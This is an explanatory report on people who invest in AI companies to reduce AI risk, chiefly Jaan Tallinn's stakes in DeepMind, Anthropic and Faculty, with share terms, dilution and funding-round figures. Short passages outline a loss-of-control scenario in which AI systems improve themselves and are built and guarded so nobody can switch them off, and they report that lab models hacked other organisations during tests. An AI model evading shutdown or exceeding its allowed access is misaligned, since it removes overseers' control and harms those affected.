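# Investing in AI companies in order to make AI safer

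## What does it mean to invest in AI companies for the sake of safety?

Some of the money behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has come from people who think the technology could kill everyone. The best-documented case is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet-calling service Skype. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn used his Skype fortune to invest more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. Two of them became leading AI developers: DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic during its first large sale of shares.

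On 5 December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that without action he expected human extinction in the next few years. Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* reported that he called for a worldwide moratorium on training new AI models. *Jaan Tallinn*, an account of the same interview by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, reported him saying that people could keep using existing models in the meantime. A few weeks earlier Anthropic had priced its shares at $83 each for a stock-market listing, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* put Tallinn's possible gain in the tens of billions of dollars.

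Jaan Tallinn is a safety-motivated investor, someone who buys shares in AI companies chiefly to lower the risks of AI, whatever profit follows. Such investors worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics have long asked Tallinn, as he put it in a 2025 online discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, "if you're concerned with AI then why do you invest in it". He conceded that the question was fair in one respect.

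### The fear behind the investments

Tallinn was persuaded by an argument about AI that improves AI, which the mathematician I. J. Good formulated in 1965. Tallinn met it about four decades later in the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2018 he told an audience at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on using evidence and reasoning to do good, that he still gave the argument great weight. AI companies employ people to write code, run experiments and design chips. Once a company's AI systems can do that work, each generation helps build the next, and improvement speeds up as the systems get better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In April 2026, Tallinn pointed out to the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that parts of it already operate, with AI writing some of the software that trains its successors and helping to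 design the chips they run on. Yudkowsky expected that AI could complete this loop very quickly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes his "default scenario", in which the first AI to modify itself past human level has at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world.

Tallinn wrote in Newsweek that humans drove many other mammals extinct without hostility, by disturbing the environments those animals needed. The argument is that AI could do the same to humans without hating them, since a machine does not need breathable air and some engineering works better in a vacuum. A common reply is that people can always switch an AI off. In response, Tallinn imagines an AI company that replaces its staff with AI one job at a time, eventually including the chief executive, and keeps developing AI throughout. If robots then build and guard the data centres,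 nobody is left in a position to switch them off. He does not put much weight on this particular scenario, since every added step makes it less probable, but he insists that there is economic pressure to remove people from the process.

Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype. About a thousand of them were scattered through a blog that Yudkowsky shared with another writer, so Tallinn wrote a program that sorted them by date and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He then emailed Yudkowsky and described preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence as "one of the top tasks for humanity", in a message quoted in Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* The two met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a restaurant at a San Francisco airport. By the following year Tallinn was giving his time to existential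 risk. In 2018 he said he missed the days of "one fairly crisp idea" of what might go wrong. By then he also took seriously a slower path, on which AI systems reach human level without understanding their own workings and people cease to be the best planners on the planet.

Estimates of how likely any of this is differ widely, and there is no agreed method for making them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%. Tallinn avoids naming a figure, but told Hsu that the chance of doom would be something like 80% if he stopped working on the problem. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of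 the relevant abilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and described the risk as unusually ambiguous. The same article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Some experts have grown more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, saw in September a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

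### Shares, rounds and votes

A share is a portion of a company's ownership. A young company that needs money creates new shares and sells them to investors. Each sale is called a funding round, and the first large rounds are named Series A, Series B and Series C, in that order. The company's valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares. It is what the company would be worth if every share were worth what the last buyer paid, not the amount investors have put in.

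Suppose a company has 90 shares and sells 10 new ones to an investor for $10 million. At $1 million per share, the company is valued at $100 million, and the investor owns 10% of it. Two years later, the company sells 25 more shares to other people at $4 million each. The investor's 10 shares are now worth $40 million, but they make up only 8% of the 125 shares. This fall in a shareholder's percentage is called dilution. Each round of this relative size reduces the investor's percentage by a fifth, so five of them would leave the investor with 10% × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%.

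Anthropic's listing shows how dilution works. Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, offered for sale about 3.4 million of his 240.6 million shares, or 1.4% of them. That sale alone would have reduced his stake in the main class of stock from 3.6% to roughly 3.55%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives a figure of 3.2% after the listing, and new shares account for most of the fall. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.) Tallinn said in September 2025 that several rounds since the Series A had heavily diluted the stake held by his investment company, Metaplanet, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The size of that stake is not public. As the company succeeds, an investor who bought shares partly to have a say in the company therefore gets richer but loses influence.

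Percentages also matter less than they seem to, because a share of a company's ownership may not bring an equal share of the votes. An ordinary share usually carries one vote, but a company can also sell non-voting shares, which give their owner part of the profits and no say in decisions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million worth of these from Anthropic after the Series A. A company can also give a few special shares many more votes than the rest. At Anthropic after the listing, as Financial Express explains, a single share held by an entity that the seven founders run carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and holders of ordinary shares have the rest. A separate trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.

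A company's board of directors oversees its management and makes its largest decisions. Large early investors often negotiate a place on it. A board seat comes with a vote, while an observer can attend meetings and speak but not vote. Tallinn once sat on DeepMind's board as an "investor director", according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

Getting the money out takes time too. Shares in a private company have no open market, so an investor can be worth billions on paper and have little cash. Going public does not fully solve this, because earlier shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell, to keep insiders from flooding the market in the first days. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Up to 316 million shares become eligible for sale on the first trading day and roughly 1.6 billion within 76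 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, with later releases tied to the dates of the company's financial results. Tallinn has called the difficulty of selling "a big constraint" on his giving. It is especially a problem for investors who believe they may have only a few years left to spend the money usefully.

### Two kinds of AI company

The term "AI company" covers businesses that affect AI risk in very different ways. Research labs, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly work on building more capable general AI. Application companies sell products or services built with existing AI methods and do not try to advance general AI. Faculty, a British data-analysis firm in which Metaplanet held just under 9%, is an application company. In 2020 it helped the UK government forecast ventilator availability during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Fortune (2020)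 reported.

Investing in a research lab helps fund the experiments that safety-motivated investors fear, while investing in an application company does so at most indirectly. Arguments for or against one kind of investment therefore may not apply to the other. Tallinn distinguished the labs from other AI companies in 2018, when he compared their usual pitch to that of a startup promising to do fundamental physics and then turn the discoveries into a commercial advantage. He thought such plans "almost never" worked. This has turned out to be a poor forecast of profit, but he also identified a lasting tension in these companies between doing research and having to sell something.

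### How the strategy differs from its neighbours

Faculty illustrates the difference between an investment and a grant, because Tallinn both bought shares in the firm and gave it cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency was worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and about $316,000 in March 2020. A donor can attach a purpose to a gift but gets no ownership or return. A buyer of new shares gets a claim on future profits and perhaps some votes, and the company can generally spend the money as it chooses.

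When Tallinn donates money, he strongly prefers nonprofits. In 2018 he explained this with an idea from computer science, that a system optimising for two targets will be excellent at neither. A company that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. By that reasoning, funding safety research is a poor reason to buy shares in a lab, since a nonprofit would do the research better. Buying shares for the sake of safety makes sense only if it achieves something a donation cannot.

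Venture capital is harder to tell apart from safety-motivated investing. A venture capital firm pools other people's money and buys shares in young companies, hoping that a few big successes will make up for the failures. It can invest in the same funding round, and on the same terms, as someone who invests because they fear what AI might do. But their aims differ, so they have to ask different questions before investing. A venture capitalist wants to know whether the company will grow, while a safety-motivated investor also has to ask whether that growth would make the world better off, and may be unable to tell. This problem is called sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance, as distinct from not knowing how much. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that he could not recall having had that worry about a startup in any field except AI.

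Motives are hard to check from outside, and one person can have several. Tallinn also owns part of a tunnelling company and of a maker of smart rings, and in *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* he told Müür that cryptocurrency companies had been his leading investments. People familiar with the Anthropic deal told the broadcaster CNBC that he had not expected it to be profitable, which is some evidence of his aim beyond his own word.

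Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually pays another shareholder. The company receives money only when it sells new shares, as in a listing. Otherwise, the purchase can help the company only indirectly, by raising its share price. A small buyer will not get a board seat either. Someone who worries about AI can still use such shares for mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value in scenarios where the problem they want to solve is worst, so that they have more money to spend on it. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares should rise when safety work is most urgent.

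### Four routes to a safer outcome, and the main objection

Supporters of the strategy claim that it can make AI safer in four ways.

The first is displacement. A lab raising money will take it from someone, and Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The amount of displacement is the share of an investor's money that only replaces money others would have supplied.

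Another is influence. An early shareholder knows the founders and may be present when they make decisions. Tallinn had this in mind when he wrote in Newsweek of having "a voice of concern from the inside".

A third route is to favour the more careful teams, so that they are ahead of reckless ones when AI becomes dangerous. Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, planned for a time to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to work on safety.

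The last approach is to give the profits away. Tallinn roughly described his policy in 2025 as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". His published list of donations shows that he has given about $170 million to AI safety efforts, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile.

The objection to all four is that the money speeds up the development of the AI it is meant to make safe. It pays for more powerful systems, and it can worsen race dynamics by adding another competitor, which increases the pressure on developers to move faster and take fewer precautions so as not to fall behind. Tallinn shared this concern when Anthropic was starting up. He told Semafor he was glad of a company that cared about safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation".

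Amodei had raised a more general form of this worry ten years earlier. In a 2011 phone call, which ERR recounts from a published transcript, Tallinn compared his work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei, then working with the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that there might be no bomb, and that the actions people thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn answers critics who raise this worry about his investments by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere without him.

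## Which research labs have safety-motivated investors backed, and on what terms?

Safety-motivated investors have invested in two leading research labs, DeepMind in the early 2010s and Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. Private companies do not have to publish who owns their shares, so most figures come from databases, press estimates and the investors' remarks. These sources sometimes conflict, even on whether Tallinn put money into a third lab, OpenAI.

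### DeepMind

Tallinn's fund bought shares in DeepMind's Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. In popular accounts, he and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, funded DeepMind from the start, but Tallinn has said that his fund took no part in the Series A. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested before Tallinn's fund did. The amount Tallinn paid and the valuations are not public.

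A shareholder with 1% cannot elect a director alone, so Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board depended on the company or its larger shareholders agreeing to it. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him telling the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be present and talk to people. The article applies this reasoning to both DeepMind and Anthropic. If access is the aim, the size of the stake matters less than whether the founders will listen to a small shareholder.

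Elon Musk also bought DeepMind shares and gave a similar reason. He told CNBC in 2014, after Google had bought the company, that he was not after a return and wanted to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might turn out badly. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Musk first became worried through his experience as a DeepMind investor. If so, that worry cannot be why he bought the shares, though it may be why he kept them.

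Tallinn was already worried by 2009, and DeepMind's founders only started the company in 2010, so Kahn was wrong to give the same account of him.

Thiel's motive is less clear. He had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, so he knew the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But Founders Fund could have invested simply to make a return, as venture capital firms ordinarily do.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Prices reported in the press ranged from about $400 million to $650 million, so a 1% stake would have been worth about $4 million to $6.5 million. A shareholder with 1% could not have blocked the sale, and after it, the former shareholders had no stake through which to influence DeepMind.

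### Vicarious and OpenAI

Musk's remark to CNBC also covered Vicarious, a Californian startup that was trying to build general AI modeled on the human brain. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a page compiled largely from secondary sources, Moskovitz also invested in Vicarious. He has since described his views in those years as closer to the optimists'. His investment is therefore a poor example of safety-motivated investing, even though he later became a major funder of AI safety.

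Published accounts differ on whether Tallinn backed OpenAI. Kahn called him an early backer, again comparing him to Musk. Semafor reported in 2023 that Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but never put money in. Both journalists had spoken to Tallinn, but Semafor's account is better. It is more specific, and it suggests how the mistake could have arisen, since someone might easily remember an offer of money as a payment. Kahn's article was about a gift to another company and mentioned OpenAI only in passing, in the same paragraphs that got the order of events at DeepMind wrong.

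OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its first backers were donors rather than shareholders. One was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gives away much of the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). A donation could therefore come with a board vote, which some much larger share purchases did not.

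### Anthropic's Series A

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought it was not paying enough attention to safety. CzechCrunch reported that Tallinn was among the first people they approached, but Semafor, which interviewed him, reported that he got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. Tallinn later led Anthropic's Series A, meaning he was the main investor and would normally have negotiated the price.

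The company announced the round in May 2021. It raised $124 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and others, according to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that cites the announcement. Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy, which would help explain why the named investors were mostly wealthy individuals.

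Not all of them invested for safety reasons. Tallinn's motive is the best documented, through his own statements and the report that he did not expect a profit. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, very likely had a safety motive too, because it is a nonprofit grantmaker concerned with severe risks from new technology and has funded research on getting AI systems to cooperate. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has no documented safety motive for this investment. McClave, who invested again the following year, has not publicly explained his reasons either.

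Moskovitz falls in between. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and TIME counts it among the biggest philanthropic funders of AI safety research. In 2023 Moskovitz signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He is more hopeful than Tallinn. Longterm Wiki quotes him comparing AI safety to wearing a seat belt on the way to somewhere good, and saying that he does not understand people who are certain either way about whether AI will destroy humanity. His concern is well documented, but it does not show why he bought these shares.

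Sources also disagree about who the buyer was. NDTV Profit says Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, whereas the list based on the announcement names him personally. The list is closer to the source, and it fits better with his later moving shares into a nonprofit, which he would not have needed to do if a grantmaker had held them all along.

### What the Series A money bought

Sources give two valuations for the round, which imply different stakes for the investors. NDTV Profit gives $461 million, a figure from the financial database PitchBook. Äripäev and CzechCrunch give $623 million, as does *Anthropic stock*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge estimates valuations from the charters that companies file with the state. On its figures, Anthropic sold about 48.6 million shares at $2.57 each, or 20% of the company. At a valuation of $461 million,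 the same money would have bought 27%.

The money just raised does not alone explain the gap between the two valuations, because subtracting the $124.6 million raised from $623 million leaves about $498 million, still well above $461 million. Forge's estimate is preferable because it starts from the company's own filings. The newspapers that repeat the number may have taken it from the same source, so they add little independent support.

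The shares were preferred shares, the usual kind in venture capital. According to Forge's list of the terms, holders had a choice if someone bought Anthropic or the company closed down. They could either take back what they had paid before ordinary shareholders received anything, or convert each preferred share into one ordinary share and divide the proceeds with everyone else. If an investor had paid $10 million for 10% of a company that then sold for $50 million, converting would bring only $5 million, so the investor would take the $10 million back. If the company sold for $500 million, the investor would convert and receive $50 million. The shares also gave a first claim to a 6% dividend, but only in years when the company chose to pay one.

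These terms protect an investor's money and don't affect how carefully the company develops AI. Forge lists the same terms for every later round, including those in which hedge funds and Amazon bought shares. Tallinn and his fellow investors therefore got standard financial terms for a venture deal, at an early price. Any special influence would have had to come from votes, board seats or separate agreements.

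The Series A shares probably carried votes. Tallinn has not said so outright, but he has pointed out that the shares later sold to Bankman-Fried's firm were non-voting, which suggests that the Series A shares were different. He also could have taken a board seat but chose not to. He told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on the board, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of Yudkowsky's institute who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn considered Muehlhauser a good representative of his concerns.

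CzechCrunch cites a Forbes estimate that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic over its first two rounds, through Metaplanet. If he had invested all of it in the first round, which valued the company at $623 million, he would have owned at most 9.6%. Forbes puts his stake after the 2026 listing at 1.15%.

### Bankman-Fried's non-voting shares

Anthropic raised another $580 million in its Series B in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, led the round, and his firms supplied about $500 million. The other investors included Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

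Accounts differ on which of Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested. Fortune names his exchange, FTX, while CzechCrunch says he led the round with his trading firm, Alameda Research. He controlled both, so the difference matters more to their creditors than for understanding his motive.

Fortune reports that Bankman-Fried backed several efforts to reduce the danger that powerful AI could wipe out humanity. He was also a trader who made large bets on many young companies, and it is hard to separate the two motives because the purchase served both safety and profit. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake to repay customers, so the profits did not fund AI safety work.

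Anthropic's share price rose from $2.57 in the Series A to $11.23 in the Series B. If Bankman-Fried's firms paid the Series B price, their $500 million bought about 44.5 million shares, or roughly 12% of the company. That was four times the money raised in the whole Series A, for slightly fewer shares. The shares had no votes, so existing voters kept control of Anthropic and the investment was a very weak way to influence the company.

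Anthropic has continued to separate investment from voting power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a report on a draft of the company's filing for its 2026 listing, describes several classes of shares with different functions. One class gives minimal voting rights to Anthropic's strategic partners, the large companies that invest in it and do business with it. This limits what commercial investors can demand, but it would equally limit a safety-motivated investor who put in a large sum late.

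### Who paid for the rest

After the Series B, Anthropic's funding came mostly from technology companies and large investment funds. The table uses Forge's figures and gives the highest price when a company sold shares at several prices in one round.

| Round | Date | Raised | Price per share | Valuation | Buyers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $125 million | $2.57 | $623 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt |
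| Series B and early Google money | 2022 to February 2023 | $982 million | $11.23 | $4.0 billion | Bankman-Fried, Tallinn, Google |
| Series C | May 2023 | $446 million | $11.23 | $4.6 billion | Google, Salesforce, Zoom |
| Series D | October 2023 to March 2024 | $1.3 billion | $30.00 | $18.4 billion | Google, Amazon |
| Series E | November 2024 to March 2025 | $7.3 billion | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | Amazon, Lightspeed |
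| Series F | September 2025 | $13.0 billion | $140.97 | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30.0 billion | $259.14 | $380 billion | Coatue, Founders Fund |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65.0 billion | $589.01 | $965 billion | Altimeter, Sequoia |

In the second row, Forge has evidently combined two investments into a single $981.5 million Series B dated February 2023. The round that Bankman-Fried led raised $580 million the year before. Forge also lists Google among the buyers, and Semafor reported in 2023 that Google had recently invested $300 million. These figures still leave about $100 million unexplained.

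Forge's lists of buyers are less reliable than its prices. The Series A list includes about a dozen names missing from the announced list, and it names McClave twice, once as James and once as Jim. The Series C list includes Tallinn and Moskovitz, which would mean both kept buying in 2023. But it also includes FTX's venture arm, and FTX had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Forge may have carried over the names of existing shareholders. The Forbes estimate puts Tallinn in the first two rounds only.

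The eight rounds add up to about $118 billion. The Series A and the $580 million raised in 2022 together make up 0.6% of that, even counting investors such as Schmidt who had no known safety motive. Safety-motivated investors were important to Anthropic's finances for about a year, when the company was small, and negligible afterwards, though these figures don't show whether it needed their money even then.

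The number of shares grew about elevenfold between May, when the price was $589, and the listing, when it was $83, so the lower price did not reflect a fall in the company's value. Most of the increase seems to have come from a split that replaced each old share with about ten new ones.

### What became of Moskovitz's stake

According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred at least part of their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 so that any returns would go to philanthropy. Its source is Coacci (2025), *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, a Fortune profile of the couple, who by then had given away more than $4 billion. Longterm Wiki in one place dates the transfer to November 2025, but that is when Fortune published the profile, so the transfer may have happened earlier that year.

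How much they gave up depends on when they made the transfer. Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz invested $20 million to $50 million and still held 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic in early 2026. In March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, a stake of that size was worth roughly $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, so the $500 million transfer could have been anywhere from a third of it to all of it. By September the valuation had tripled, and the same $500 million would have been between a tenth and a third.

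The top of that range is doubtful. Forbes estimates that Tallinn spent more than Moskovitz and has only 1.15%, so Moskovitz could own twice as much only if he had paid a much lower price per share. Longterm Wiki reports that he invested in a "seed" round before the Series A, but the EA Forum describes the Series A as Anthropic's first round. Longterm Wiki's dollar figures for the stake are also too high, because it values Anthropic at $595 billion in the Series G, while Forge gives $380 billion.

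By moving his shares to a nonprofit, Moskovitz gave up his personal profit on them, which is some evidence that he was not holding them to get richer. The transfer did not give Anthropic money or take any from it, because the company had received his investment in 2021 and had long since spent it. The nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's value rises.

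## What can a stake in a company that only applies AI achieve?

DeepMind and Anthropic are two of Tallinn's many investments. His investment company, Metaplanet, had backed more than 150 startups by 2023 and made more than 50 successful exits, in which it sold its shares or otherwise cashed out, according to Motherbase's *Metaplanet*. Altss' *Metaplanet Holdings*, a profile on a site about investment firms, puts the number of companies on Metaplanet's own website at more than 170. Most of these companies do not try to build general AI, and some have little to do with AI.

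### What Metaplanet owns

Between 2021 and 2025, Metaplanet joined 33 funding rounds at 28 European companies. Tech.eu's *Metaplanet* classes only four of those deals as AI, fewer than in financial technology or health. VCBacked's *Metaplanet* lists 67 holdings in a range of industries. Vortexa, in London, sells data on energy and freight. Leash Bio, in Salt Lake City, uses machine learning to design drugs. Kingdom Technologies, in Glasgow, makes robotic lawn mowers for large grounds, and Vok Bikes, in Tallinn, makes cargo bikes for delivery firms.

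Altss describes the same portfolio as concentrated in AI, computational biology, energy, space and blockchain technology. The two descriptions differ partly because a company like Leash Bio can count as either biotechnology or AI. Not every AI holding is clearly an application company. VCBacked lists Conjecture, a London company, as working on both AI safety and products, but the listing is too short to show how much general AI research Conjecture does.

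It is harder to tell how much of its own money Metaplanet puts into each company. VCBacked gives an average of $10.5 million, but it seems to have added up whole funding rounds, including other investors' money. VCBacked also counts grants and loans to the companies, so an entry for 2026 may show only that a company raised money that year, whether or not Metaplanet supplied any.

### What a small shareholder can do

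Metaplanet promises founders a "no-meddling attitude", according to a December 2025 copy of its home page in NetAtlas, a database of websites. The same page describes an evergreen fund (one with no fixed date by which it must sell everything and pay its investors back) with a single limited partner (an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund). That partner is presumably Tallinn. If so, he can hold shares for decades, or accept a lower return for the sake of safety, without having to persuade other investors. But he has told founders that he will not use his shares to steer them, so any effect on safety has to come from something other than control.

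Stakes in companies that only apply AI may give an investor useful information. An investor who hears from a hundred such companies can learn early what AI is good enough to do, which jobs it is replacing and where it fails. But a drug-design or freight-data company has no special insight into how a lab trains its next model.

Contacts are another possible benefit. Tallinn told Müür in 2021 that he had found startups through the Thiel Fellowship, Peter Thiel's programme for young founders, and that a good portfolio attracts better companies because they want a well-known investor. A reputation built on application companies could in principle help an investor gain access to a lab. But it does not explain Tallinn's most important contact, Amodei, with whom he was already discussing AI risk by phone in 2011, the year Metaplanet started.

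A donor can also use any gains from a stake to pay for safety work, and can meet people through the investment who would do that work well. But the stake gives no control over how anyone trains general AI. Even an investor who owned all of an application company would control only what that company builds and which models it buys.

### Faculty

Tallinn used one of these stakes as a starting point for safety work. Metaplanet bought shares in Faculty at the seed stage, the small first sale of shares before a Series A. Tallinn later gave the company 350 Ether and 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $750,000 in total. He told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and that converting it first would have meant paying capital gains tax and giving less.

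The gift was for work on the faults of existing AI, such as bias and decisions that nobody can explain. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, said it helped the company hire several AI safety experts. Faculty's research programme aimed to make AI fair, private, robust and explainable. The company built tools that help users see how a complex system reaches a decision, looked for ways to detect bias, and worked on machine learning that can tell causes from correlations. Kahn does not separate what the gift paid for from what Faculty would have done anyway. Faculty also kept most of the donation unspent on its books at first, selling about $144,000 worth of Ether in the year to March 2020.

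Tallinn argued that this research could also matter for existential risk. Methods that show why a medical system recommends a treatment might also reveal the intentions of a system smarter than its makers. But in 2018 he said it was not obvious that work on near-term problems would carry over to superhuman systems, and in 2021 he described making existing AI safe as a job for other people, while he focused on sudden increases in what AI can do. The link between Faculty's research and Tallinn's main fear is plausible, but he did not rely on it heavily.

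A gift to a company also benefits its shareholders. Metaplanet owned just under 9% of Faculty, so if the gift merely replaced money that Faculty would have spent on the same research, about nine cents of every dollar went back to Tallinn as a more valuable stake and the rest went to the other owners. The gift improved safety only to the extent that it funded research Faculty would otherwise have skipped. Faculty's customers had their own reasons to want explainable systems, so Faculty would probably have done some of the research anyway.

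Faculty no longer has independent shareholders. The consulting firm Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the company and completed the purchase in March (Accenture, 2026). More than 400 Faculty staff joined Accenture, which has about 784,000 employees. Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined the committee that runs the firm. Accenture lists AI safety among Faculty's services, but this does not show whether the research that Tallinn funded has continued.

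The price is not public. StartupTalky's *Accenture Completes Acquisition of UK AI Firm Faculty and Names New CTO* mentions reports of a figure near $1 billion without saying whose they are. At that price, a 9% stake would have brought in about $90 million, or less if later rounds had diluted it. That would be over a hundred times the value of the gift, so Tallinn may eventually do more for safety with the proceeds than the gift did directly. The sale also made Warner, whom Tallinn had backed from the start, chief technology officer of Accenture, a very large employer. He is a useful contact, but Accenture applies AI for its clients, and his new post gives him no authority over the labs.

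### Can one company pursue two goals?

Tallinn draws on computer science to argue that a system with two targets will excel at neither, which counts against giving safety money to a company like Faculty. Suppose a team can take on one of three projects. The first earns $10 million and does 1 unit of good for safety, the second earns $6 million and does 6 units, and the third earns $1 million and does 10. A company seeking only profit picks the first, and a nonprofit seeking only safety picks the third. A company that wants both will probably settle on the second, which is best by neither measure. The conflict disappears only if the same project is best for both profit and safety.

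In the example, every organisation has one team. In practice, a company that earns money can attract investors and hire more people than a nonprofit that depends on donations. If the mixed company can afford two teams, it does 12 units of good, compared with the nonprofit's 10. The argument shows that mixed goals make each dollar less effective, but which organisation does more good in total also depends on how much money each can raise.

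Others deny that the goals conflict much. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator who now runs a fund for safety startups, wrote in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety and security "don't need to be at odds with profit and progress". Warner gave Kahn a similar argument, using the example of cars, which became faster and safer over the same period. Both men had a commercial interest in this being true. The argument is most convincing where the buyer suffers from the fault. A hospital, for example, will pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes. But when a risk falls on everyone, a customer who pays to reduce it gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so companies will tend to sell too little of that kind of safety.

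Tallinn applied the same reasoning to the labs in 2018, when he doubted that they could turn fundamental research into a commercial advantage. He thought the most capable AI groups were either in universities or in protected parts of big companies with plenty of cash. The figures below help test this view. They come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before listing its shares, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running a business exceeds its revenue.

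| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | not given |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold in two years. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. OpenAI, whose accounts the journalist Ed Zitron made public, took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Tallinn was plainly wrong that research labs could not sell what they discovered. But the labs were still losing billions of dollars through 2025, which would have looked like good evidence to someone who had shared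 his doubt in 2018.

Tallinn was closer to the truth about big companies with cash, which he thought would house the best research. The leading independent labs found customers, but they relied heavily on companies of this kind. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, own part of it, and handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft.

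### Application companies are also customers

Companies that only apply AI may not be harmless, because many of them bring revenue to the labs by renting a lab's model and paying according to how much they use it. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 came from these usage-based payments. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

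These customers now pay for most of what Anthropic does. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research. The company has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion, by thezvi's count. An investor who refuses to fund a lab but helps application companies grow therefore still helps pay for more powerful AI, though indirectly. A company's spending also tends to rise once it starts buying. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending roughly $900.

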